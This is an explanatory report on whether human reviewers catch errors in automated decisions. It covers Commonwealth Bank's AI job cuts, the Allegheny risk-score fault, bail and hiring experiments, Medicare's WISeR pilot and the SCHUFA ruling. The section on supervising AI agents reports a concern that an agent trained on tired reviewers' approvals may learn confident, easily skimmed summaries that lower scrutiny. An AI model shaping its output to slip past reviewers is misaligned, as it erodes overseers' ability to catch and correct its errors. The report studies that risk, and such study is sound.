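Commonwealth Bank confirmed in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs as part of a shift to AI, according to Reuters' *Australian lender CBA to cut 45 jobs in AI shift* (2025). It had introduced a voice bot to handle simple calls, and ITPro reported the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Staff who answered the phones disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to take calls. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to disclose its call volumes. In August the bank withdrew the cuts. A spokesperson said in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business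 considerations" and that it had apologised to the employees. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that calls would keep increasing for several months.

The bank's claim and the staff's experience could both be true. If a bot takes 2,000 calls a week but customers make 5,000 more for other reasons, staff still have 3,000 more to answer than before. To decide how many people it needs, the bank has to know the increase in customer calls as well as the number the bot takes.

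Even without any growth in calls, a reduction of 2,000 a week is small. Microsoft says the contact centre was handling 50,000 calls a day while engineers built the new system. On a five-day week, 2,000 would be 0.8% of calls, a change that ordinary weekly variation could easily hide. If a call takes eight minutes, 2,000 calls take about 267 hours, enough work for seven or eight full-time employees. To occupy 45 full-time employees, each call would have to last about 47 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but the reported fall in calls could not justify that number.

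The bank has since automated much more of its chat service. According to Microsoft, about 84.6% of "self-service messaging interactions" in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel". Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reported this as almost nine in ten customer conversations without help from an employee. Microsoft's figure is narrower because it excludes telephone calls. If the bank still receives 50,000 calls a day, they make up about three-quarters of the two million conversations its system handles each month. Microsoft also does not explain what counts as resolved, so the 84.6% may include customers who gave up.

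In July 2026 the press reported that Commonwealth Bank had cut hundreds of chat jobs at Nutun, a contractor in Johannesburg. The bank replied that it had hired more than 140 people for its Australian contact centres since January, according to People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* (2026). Both changes are consistent with software handling simple chats and staff in Australia handling harder cases, though the bank did not give this explanation. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, had written in May that "some work will be done by smaller teams", according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*.

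In 2025 the mistake was discovered because employees could see the queue and had a union that could demand the figures. People Matters notes that contractors generally fall outside the consultation and redundancy rules of Australia's Fair Work Act. If the Nutun workers saw customers struggling with the chatbot, they had less chance of making the bank listen. The union has opened a new dispute at the Fair Work Commission to learn more about the reasons for this year's cuts.

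AI does not explain all of Commonwealth Bank's job cuts. The bank announced about 120 other cuts in April, and automation had affected only six of those roles, according to a union statement in The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*.

### Rights to reach a person

Since June 2026, EU Directive 2023/2673 has given consumers who buy financial services at a distance a right to human help. If a bank, lender or insurer uses an online tool such as a chatbot, the customer can ask for a person before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. This helps customers who can't get past a chatbot, but the directive does not guarantee that the person they reach will have the authority to resolve an exception.

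The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, is stricter about complaints. When users challenge an online platform's decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. The rule exempts most small companies and would not have helped Moffatt, whose complaint concerned a fare. Article 12 separately requires online intermediaries to give users a way to contact them that does not rely only on automated tools.

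A person can supervise decisions without making them. A platform clearly satisfies Article 20(6) if an employee reads each complaint and the post it concerns. It is less clear whether the platform would comply if software proposed thousands of outcomes and one qualified employee approved them in bulk, much as Cigna's doctors allegedly signed denials.

The act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many of their decisions they reverse. A platform that almost never reverses its decisions may be moderating well or rejecting complaints without reading them. As with Medicare Advantage appeals, the figures cover only people who complained.

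## Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations? The Allegheny hotline and later experiments

Companies and agencies that leave the final decision to a person assume the person will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers can rarely test this on real cases, because nobody would deliberately give child protection staff false risk scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff received false scores by accident because of a software fault.

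### A fault in the risk scores

Call screeners at Allegheny County's child abuse and neglect hotline decide whether the county should investigate a report or close it. In August 2016 the county began giving screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. A program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates the score from records of earlier reports, criminal cases and use of public services. The score reflects how likely it is that the county will later remove a child from the home, or that someone will report the family again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the program flags the report for investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

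For some families, the program's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) write in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019. Most of the wrong scores were too low, usually by only a few points. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records.

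De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the program would have produced from correct data. They examined 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. If screeners had simply followed the score, reports showing a 13 would have had the same chance of an investigation whether or not the 13 was correct. The table shows what happened to reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

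| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Score was too low | Score was correct or too high |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that screeners sent for investigation | Almost 60% | About 30% |
| Investigated reports in which the county opened a case | More than half | 15% |

The screeners were clearly using something besides the score. The second row suggests they were right to, because the social workers who visited these families opened a case much more often.

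The Allegheny screeners did not ignore the program either, though some people stop trusting software after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency called algorithm aversion. After the county introduced the program, the share of the highest-risk reports that screeners sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%, while the share of all reports they sent stayed at about 45%. The share of investigations in which the county opened a case also rose slightly, from 18% to 21%.

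### What the screeners had besides the score

A screener first speaks to the caller and can search the county's records on everyone involved. She sees the score only after entering the details of the report. The whole process takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, so she has probably begun to form an opinion before she sees the score.

Suppose a teacher calls about a boy who often comes to school hungry, and the screener finds three earlier reports about his family. Because of a fault, the program counts none of them and gives a score of 12. The screener can decide to investigate without suspecting the fault, because it doesn't affect what the teacher told her or the three reports in front of her. The reviewer in the burst-pipe claim, however, saw only the summary that misled her.

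De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners benefited from having access to the records and time to read them, and perhaps also from having worked without the program. Cheng and Chouldechova tested the effect of experience by comparing newer staff with screeners who had handled at least 300 reports before the program arrived and 300 afterwards. The newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely, but there was no evidence that they were worse at compensating for wrong ones. Access to the records and time to read them are therefore more likely explanations, although neither study could test this by varying them.

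The screeners judged individual cases well, but this did not expose the fault, which lasted about two and a half years. A screener who investigates a family with a low score has no particular reason to report a problem, since the score is only one of the things she considers. To discover such a fault from overrides, someone would have to collect them and notice that they often involved families whose histories the program had missed.

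### Weaker evidence on wrong flags

There is much weaker evidence that screeners recognised scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57% of those that the program had flagged by mistake. But when the same researchers reanalysed the data, they found only 41 wrongly flagged reports (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which has the same main title as the earlier paper). If the 57% comes from about that many reports, its margin of error is around 15 percentage points, so the difference from 66% could easily be chance.

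The reanalysis also contains hints of automation bias. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate a family if the program had wrongly flagged it, and these investigations seemed less likely to be justified, though again the numbers were too small to be sure. A wrong flag is the closest equivalent in Allegheny to a wrong fraud alert or a wrong recommendation to deny a claim, because in each case the reviewer has to overrule the software to avoid wrongly acting against someone. The hotline is therefore better evidence that people notice risks the software missed than that they clear people it wrongly flagged.

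The fault also did not affect families at random. An incorrect zero makes a difference only when the true number is higher, so the scores that were too low probably belonged disproportionately to families with long histories. Fogliato and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence that screeners did not follow the score blindly, not as a measure of how many errors screeners caught. Even the corrected score is only what the program would have predicted from the right data, so it may be wrong about a family. Researchers could see outcomes only for families that the county investigated, so nobody knows how many of the reports that screeners closed should have stayed open.

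The same paper compared the screeners with full automation. If the program had decided alone and sent the same number of reports for investigation, it would have chosen 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports, a gap of 15 percentage points. With screeners deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points. The gap was also nine points before the program was introduced, so the screeners kept the program from widening it but did not narrow it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the GroupLens research group's account of another study of the hotline, also describes the program's recommendations as more racially disparate than the screeners' decisions.

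### Reviewers who add their own bias

Reviewers in other settings have done worse. Green and Chen (2019) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict risk for defendants awaiting trial. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, workers who saw an algorithm's risk assessment made less accurate predictions than the algorithm did alone. They also couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and they gave Black defendants higher risk predictions than white ones. The task was artificial, and the workers lacked a judge's context and experience.

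But real judges have shown similar problems. Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where an algorithm recommended release without a cash payment for defendants at moderate risk. Judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a comparable pattern in criminal sentencing in Virginia. Judges there did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so researchers could see the pattern only by analysing many sentences together.

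In another accidental experiment, people in Maryland made mistakes when working out recommended sentences. Fogliato and colleagues report that Bushway and colleagues (2012) found judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was too low by mistake, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. The judges were therefore good at catching errors only when the recommendation was too harsh. Insurance reviewers with the opposite tendency would catch wrong approvals and miss wrong denials.

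The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

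The researchers assigned 460 professionals to choose applicants without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences help explain why nationality bias remained. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, and both groups could override the fair AI.

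EU Policy Lab, the Commission's team for policy experiments, has summarised this result in two ways. It wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024), and later stressed in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that they were just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one. Both statements can be true if the overseers seldom followed either AI, but the first suggests that much of the remaining discrimination was their own.

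Unlike the Allegheny screeners, these professionals saw only the six facts about each applicant that the researchers had used to build the generic AI, such as age, income and an interview score. They could not telephone the applicant or open a file. They also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI. For loans, it classified 91.7% of applicants correctly, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI, although the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of people. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. More evidence about the applicants would not have resolved that conflict, and participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

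### Deciding first

When a reviewer reads "deny" at the top of a file, it may influence how she judges the rest, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to have her record her own decision before the software shows its recommendation. If the two differ, she has to look again, and her employer has a record of how often they disagreed. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) examined this approach as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think about a case before they accept the software's answer.

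Fogliato and colleagues cite that work and two other studies, and describe the results of such interventions as mixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to early evidence that users may also dislike systems that keep them from relying too much on AI.

Deciding first can also cause errors, because a reviewer who trusts her own judgement more will override some correct recommendations. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The table gives invented results for three reviewers.

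| | Sees the recommendation first | Decides first | Decides first, but with weaker judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 89 | 78 | 105 |

The reviewer with weaker judgement catches 40 mistakes but leaves more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone. Green and Chen's online workers also did worse than the software alone. An insurer that counts only the errors its reviewers catch would not notice the problem.

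Deciding first also takes time. If it adds five minutes to each case, the second reviewer spends about 83 extra hours to avoid 11 errors, or roughly seven and a half hours per error. That may be worthwhile for a wrongly refused operation but not for a $30 bill. An insurer could reduce the extra work by using the method only when the software recommends denial. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were denials, the extra work would fall to about 17 hours. The reviewer would also need to decide first on some cases recommended for approval, or she could guess that every case she handled this way had been recommended for denial.

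The Allegheny hotline comes close to this method without a special step, because the screener has to gather the facts before the program can calculate a score.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations do not always help reviewers see where the software has gone wrong. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), which Lumbroso summarises, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The fraud analysts described earlier also gained little or nothing from explanations. The effect seems to depend on the kind of explanation. Some of the researchers from the 2021 experiment later found that listing the factors behind a recommendation also made people more likely to accept wrong ones, whereas showing examples of similar cases improved decisions (Chen and colleagues, 2023). Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language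 models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. They also found that people were better at telling the two apart when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency.

A reviewer can check a source, such as one linked in a machine-written summary, but a chart showing that the number of weeks of physiotherapy contributed 70% of a score gives them nothing to check.

The Allegheny program did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if screeners had seen the facts behind each score, they might have noticed that a family with three earlier reports appeared to have none, and the county might have found the fault sooner. But they also suggest that screeners might have trusted those facts and stopped opening the original records.

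Warning reviewers that they may rely too much on software is easy, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it achieves much, although its warning was about discrimination and not automation bias. The researchers told professionals with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the plus or minus marks that the AI gave each applicant for gender and nationality. The professionals still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Everyone with the generic AI received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed it even more often without one.

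A more active exercise helped modestly in a University of Washington laboratory study of hiring. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious biases, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Fogliato and colleagues note that earlier experiments also found less automation bias among people who expected to answer to others for their decisions. A claims department could create that expectation by having a colleague recheck a few decisions each week and discuss them with the reviewer.

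### Fifteen seconds per answer

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. The specialists had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

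These small workshops explored how the work felt and were not designed to measure how many errors people caught. But a reviewer with a long queue faces much the same choice between glancing at every case and examining a few properly. Examining a few is useful only if she knows where the software tends to fail. Borderline scores are not a reliable guide, because the software can give an unusual case a clearly high or low score that is wrong. In Allegheny, a family whose history had disappeared from the program's data could receive a clearly low score.

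### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the experiment with Chen, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Legislators worry that an algorithm may be inaccurate or unfair, so they require a person to make the final decision. But if people can't reliably catch the algorithm's errors, this requirement doesn't protect anyone. It also gives the agency an answer to its critics and makes a flawed system easier to adopt. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who approved the recommendation instead of the officials who bought the software. Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that it is suitable for the task and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

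HMRC's child benefit exercise fits this argument well. HMRC could truthfully say that staff had decided each suspension, although its procedure no longer had them check the employment records that would have cleared thousands of parents. Similarly, when members of UnitedHealthcare's committee asked about bias in a tool that picks out evidence, they were told that the doctor or nurse remained responsible for verifying that evidence.

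Allegheny is the best reply to Green's claim that people can't do the job. The screeners compensated for many wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should leave staff free to contradict the software. But the case doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence in advance. The county learned how its screeners handle wrong scores only because the program malfunctioned for months and officials let researchers study the fault. The results also don't apply to a reviewer who has two minutes and no access to the records. Before citing Allegheny in defence of its own reviewers, an insurer would have to give them about half an hour, a telephone and the file.

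### Does supervising software erode skill?

Mitchell and colleagues make a different argument about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a person who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it and so becomes worse at spotting mistakes. A beginner may never learn the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, since operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine becomes more reliable.

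Frequent requests for approval make this worse, because people stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop. An agent trained on what tired reviewers approve may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful.

Some people may adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. The difference is real, but much of their evidence comes from programmers, students and people's accounts of their own attention. It does not show how quickly a claims reviewer or fraud analyst would lose skill.

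The Allegheny hotline provides some evidence from real cases. The newer screeners, who had never worked there without the program, followed its scores more closely, which fits the argument. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign that they were worse at compensating for wrong scores. Those screeners still answered the calls, questioned the callers and searched the records, so they were practising the skills they needed to disagree with the program. An analyst who only confirms an agent's finished report on a suspicious account gets no such practice, so loss of skill is a greater danger with the newest bank systems than it was at the hotline.

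Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do some cases without AI, rotate between tasks, and work without targets that reward quick approval. They also suggest planting known errors among the agent's outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. An insurer could do this with closed claims, so that a missed error would not harm a patient. If a reviewer caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the insurer could estimate her detection rate at 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The planted errors would have to include omissions like the missing sister, because a test made up only of wrong dates and invented documents would overstate how well reviewers do. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that constant monitoring has drawbacks. Employers may use the results to discipline staff, and reviewers may learn to look for the planted errors and little else.

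## Laws that require a person to decide: Medicare's WISeR pilot and the SCHUFA ruling

Lawmakers have rarely followed Green's advice to demand evidence that human oversight works before an agency or company relies on it. Most laws on automated decisions only require a person to take part, and they describe that role in a word or two, such as "review", "determine" or "meaningful involvement". The choice of word can determine whether a doctor who signs denials in batches complies. In the United States, most of these rules concern denials of medical care, and one has governed a Medicare pilot since January 2026. European law covers many kinds of automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has ruled that a score can itself be the decision, even if another company formally makes the choice.

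### How a request reaches a WISeR contractor

Original Medicare, the version the US government runs itself, seldom required prior authorization before 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) then introduced it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, runs until the end of 2031. CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and steroid injections for back pain. In each state, a technology company handles the requests.

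A doctor can send a request to the company through its website or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. The doctor can also treat the patient without asking, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, so the doctor or patient may have to bear the cost. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the company 72 hours to answer a request sent through its website, or two days if a delay could seriously endanger the patient.

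The software may approve a request without a clinician, and CMS wants such "auto-approvals" wherever possible. A refusal, which CMS calls a non-affirmation, needs a licensed clinician. Aetna uses the same one-sided routing, but WISeR's reviewers work for the technology company, according to CMS, and that company earns money from refusals.

CMS describes the clinician's job in two ways. Its page on the model says "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine all recommendations for non-payment. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says a clinician reviews each refusal "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". Under the first description the clinician starts from the evidence, but under the second the clinician may start from a refusal the software proposed. Neither description sets a minimum time for the review.

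The reviewers should at least have better evidence than Cigna's medical directors had, because a request must include the relevant visit notes, test results and earlier treatments. If the company refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to speak to a clinician. But that conversation can happen only after a refusal, whereas the medical director in the opening section's MRI claim could telephone the family doctor before deciding.

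### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays the companies a share of the money their refusals save and nothing for approvals. For each refusal, it starts from the average cost of the service in the region, applies a discount and a payment rate, and adjusts the result for the quality of the company's decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has sued for the pilot's records, put the rate at up to 20% of savings, according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at 25% and reports that CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

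CMS answers that several rules discourage wrong refusals. It pays the company only once per patient for a given service, and pays nothing if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. The company bears the cost of handling every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions, lowers a company's payments if its decisions are inaccurate, and can remove it from the pilot.

According to EFF, a CMS reporting guide shows that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a service costs $1,000 after the discount and the company's rate is 20%. A refusal that stands earns the company $200, or $180 after the largest reduction. If doctors overturn half of its wrong refusals, the company still earns an average of $90 per wrong refusal, before its own costs. The threat of removal could outweigh this, because the company would lose all its future income, but only if CMS audits enough cases to find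 the errors and is willing to act on them.

Medicare Advantage insurers have a similar incentive, and they keep all of the savings. But an insurer that refuses too much care may lose members to a competitor, whereas patients in Original Medicare can't switch WISeR contractors without moving to another state or leaving Original Medicare.

### Delays and approval rates

The companies have often missed the 72-hour limit. EFF found a request in the records that had gone unanswered for 83 days. *In Letter to RFK Jr., Cantwell Demands Changes*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, says providers in Washington reported waiting 15 to 20 days for decisions. It also cites the state's hospital association, which said procedures that used to take place within two weeks now took four to eight. Cantwell wants to end the pilot, but CMS has also acknowledged a problem. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action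 Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that the agency ordered Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, to submit a corrective action plan for missing the time limit.

Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks before Virtix refused him a steroid injection, then another four weeks for an approval. Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* describes an 83-year-old Seattle man with a narrowed spinal canal who can barely walk 100 yards. The man said that the refusal of one part of his treatment had blocked the whole procedure.

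A company can harm patients through delays without refusing any requests, and a rule about who may refuse does not prevent this. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its system was ready, because CMS would not delay the start. This should have protected patients at Medicare's expense, but in March doctors in Ohio complained of waiting weeks for answers, and one had waited more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes on the claim.

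The lowest published approval rate is from Washington, where one contractor approved 47% of the requests it decided up to 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. This matches EFF's finding that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that doctors obtained approval on the first try for 62% of requests, according to a Washington Post report cited in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says that its technology is "never used to deny care" and only automates approvals. That claim is consistent with the 62% rate if clinicians issue all the refusals.

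Mondaq gives a much higher approval rate for Medicare Advantage, about 92%, but that figure covers every kind of care, while CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected misuse. The 47% may also count resubmissions separately. If so, a patient whose doctor succeeded on the third attempt would add two refusals and one approval, a rate of 33%, even though she got the treatment. The rate also doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. In its published reply to such concerns, CMS says that a clinician reviews each refusal, audits check decisions against Medicare's criteria, and the companies pay a penalty for errors. The audits could show how many refusals were wrong if CMS published the results. In June, Representative DelBene's office (2026) complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot.

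Use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six pilot states compared with others, according to a JAMA research letter described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Services that did not need authorization showed no significant change, so the new requirement is the likely cause. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Some of the fall presumably comes from refusals, some from delays and some from doctors who no longer ask, in which case there is no request for a clinician to review.

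### What EFF asked for and received

EFF sent CMS a Freedom of Information Act request on 29 January 2026 and sued on 25 March. *Freedom of Information Act Request* (Noble, 2026) lists 14 kinds of record, including the companies' contracts and applications, the payment method, training manuals, audits, and any tests of the software for accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations. EFF also asked for data on how often doctors resubmit refused requests or appeal denied claims, and with what result.

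CMS had released about 1,000 pages of records by September. On 27 October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages. The records include all six contracts, weekly status reports, complaints from doctors, and 66 companies' applications to join the pilot. They also show that CMS had demanded information or corrective plans from at least four of the six companies within three months.

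EFF's list of the records includes no results from tests of the software, and EFF says important questions about the AI systems remain. The records show a good deal about delays and money, but little about the review. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how long clinicians spend on a case, whether they see a recommendation first, and how often they approve a request that the software did not.

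Those answers will matter more if the pilot grows. In a 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. This summer, Senate Republicans voted down an attempt to end the pilot. CMS has also planned to exempt doctors with a strong record, which would leave clinicians fewer requests to read. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) gives the threshold as 90% approval on at least ten requests.

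### Would a batch signature comply?

PxDx is a useful test of the American rules. Suppose a doctor sees a procedure code, a diagnosis code and the coverage policy, has the power to refuse, and signs fifty denials together without opening any medical records. Cigna disputes parts of this description, and some of the rules below don't apply to the plans or claims in its case. The table covers only the wording of the rules.

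| Rule | What it requires | Would the batch signature comply? |
|---|---|---|
| WISeR | A clinician determines or confirms each refusal | Possibly, if confirming is enough |
| Medicare Advantage rule | A qualified professional reviews each medical denial, and the insurer considers the patient's history and clinical notes | No, if nobody considered the notes |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed professional decides after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances | Probably not |
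| Arizona's HB 2175 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgement | Not if the doctor signs it unread |
| Nebraska's LB 77 and Maryland's HB 820 | The insurer does not deny care solely on the basis of AI or an algorithm | Perhaps, on a literal reading |

The federal rule for Medicare Advantage has applied since January 2024. That year, CMS told insurers that software may predict how long a patient will need a nursing facility, but the prediction alone can't justify ending coverage. This would forbid a denial based only on an nH Predict forecast. It would not clearly forbid a staff target that brings a patient's case to a doctor on the predicted day, because the doctor could still consider the patient's notes and apply Medicare's criteria.

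The rule has not ensured good first decisions. It was already in force in June 2024, when insurers issued the nursing-facility denials that the Inspector General studied. Insurers reversed nearly all of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. Either professionals reviewed those denials and insurers still reversed many of them on appeal, or some insurers did not follow the rule.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other competent professional may decide medical necessity, and software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. The ban on delay could affect triage. If software approves one patient's scan at once and sends another's to human review because she has had too little physiotherapy, it has arguably delayed her care for a medical reason. An insurer would reply that the review causes the delay and that the law requires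 the review. On a strict reading, the law would forbid the automated approvals that most critics want insurers to keep.

Arizona's newer law addresses batches more directly. Mondaq quotes its requirement that medical directors "individually review" denials and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". A doctor who signs forty-seven claims unseen has not reviewed them individually. One who looks at each for a second might claim to have done so, but could hardly exercise independent medical judgement based on two codes. An Indiana law passed in March 2026 stops insurers from using automated systems to cut a claim to a cheaper billing code on medical grounds unless a person has reviewed the patient's medical record. The law would not cover PxDx, which denied claims outright, but its wording would suit denials well.

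"Solely" is the weakest of these tests, because an insurer can argue that any doctor's signature satisfies it. The patient can answer that a doctor who had only the software's information and always agreed with it added nothing to the decision.

These state laws also leave out many patients, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating employers' self-funded health plans and overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that went beyond health insurance, but legislators postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law keeps a right to human review of adverse decisions but limits when a company has to provide it.

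Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so insurers still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

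### Why a credit score can be a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant whom the courts call OQ. She then asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

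The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

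In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" broadly and ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

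The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it would have had no obligations to her under the rules on automated decisions.

The ruling does not ban credit scores, and the German court still had to consider whether an exception applied. The Court of Justice also did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A lender could reduce its reliance on the score by having staff examine applicants' income and debts and approve some people with low scores. A promise in its contract with SCHUFA that staff use their own judgement should not be enough if they almost never do.

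### The same reasoning for fraud scores

Suppose a company sells fraud scores to banks, and one bank closes 980 of the 1,000 accounts that the company marks as high risk. The bank's reliance on the score resembles the finding about loans in OQ's case. Closing a customer's main account can affect her as seriously as refusing her a loan, so a court could well treat the score as the decision even though an analyst clicked "close" each time.

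The bank might argue that its analysts agree with the score because it is usually right. It could test this by hiding the score from them for a random sample of the marked accounts. If the analysts still closed 95% of these accounts, they would have good grounds for saying they made their own decisions. If they closed only 60%, the score would account for many of the closures. The Allegheny screeners showed this kind of independence without a planned experiment when they investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low.

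The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling is harder to apply when a score only sends an account to an investigator who reads the full file, because the score determines which accounts are reviewed and the investigator decides the outcome. But if the bank freezes the account during a long wait for review, it may already have significantly affected the customer, whereas a text message asking her to confirm a card payment would not.

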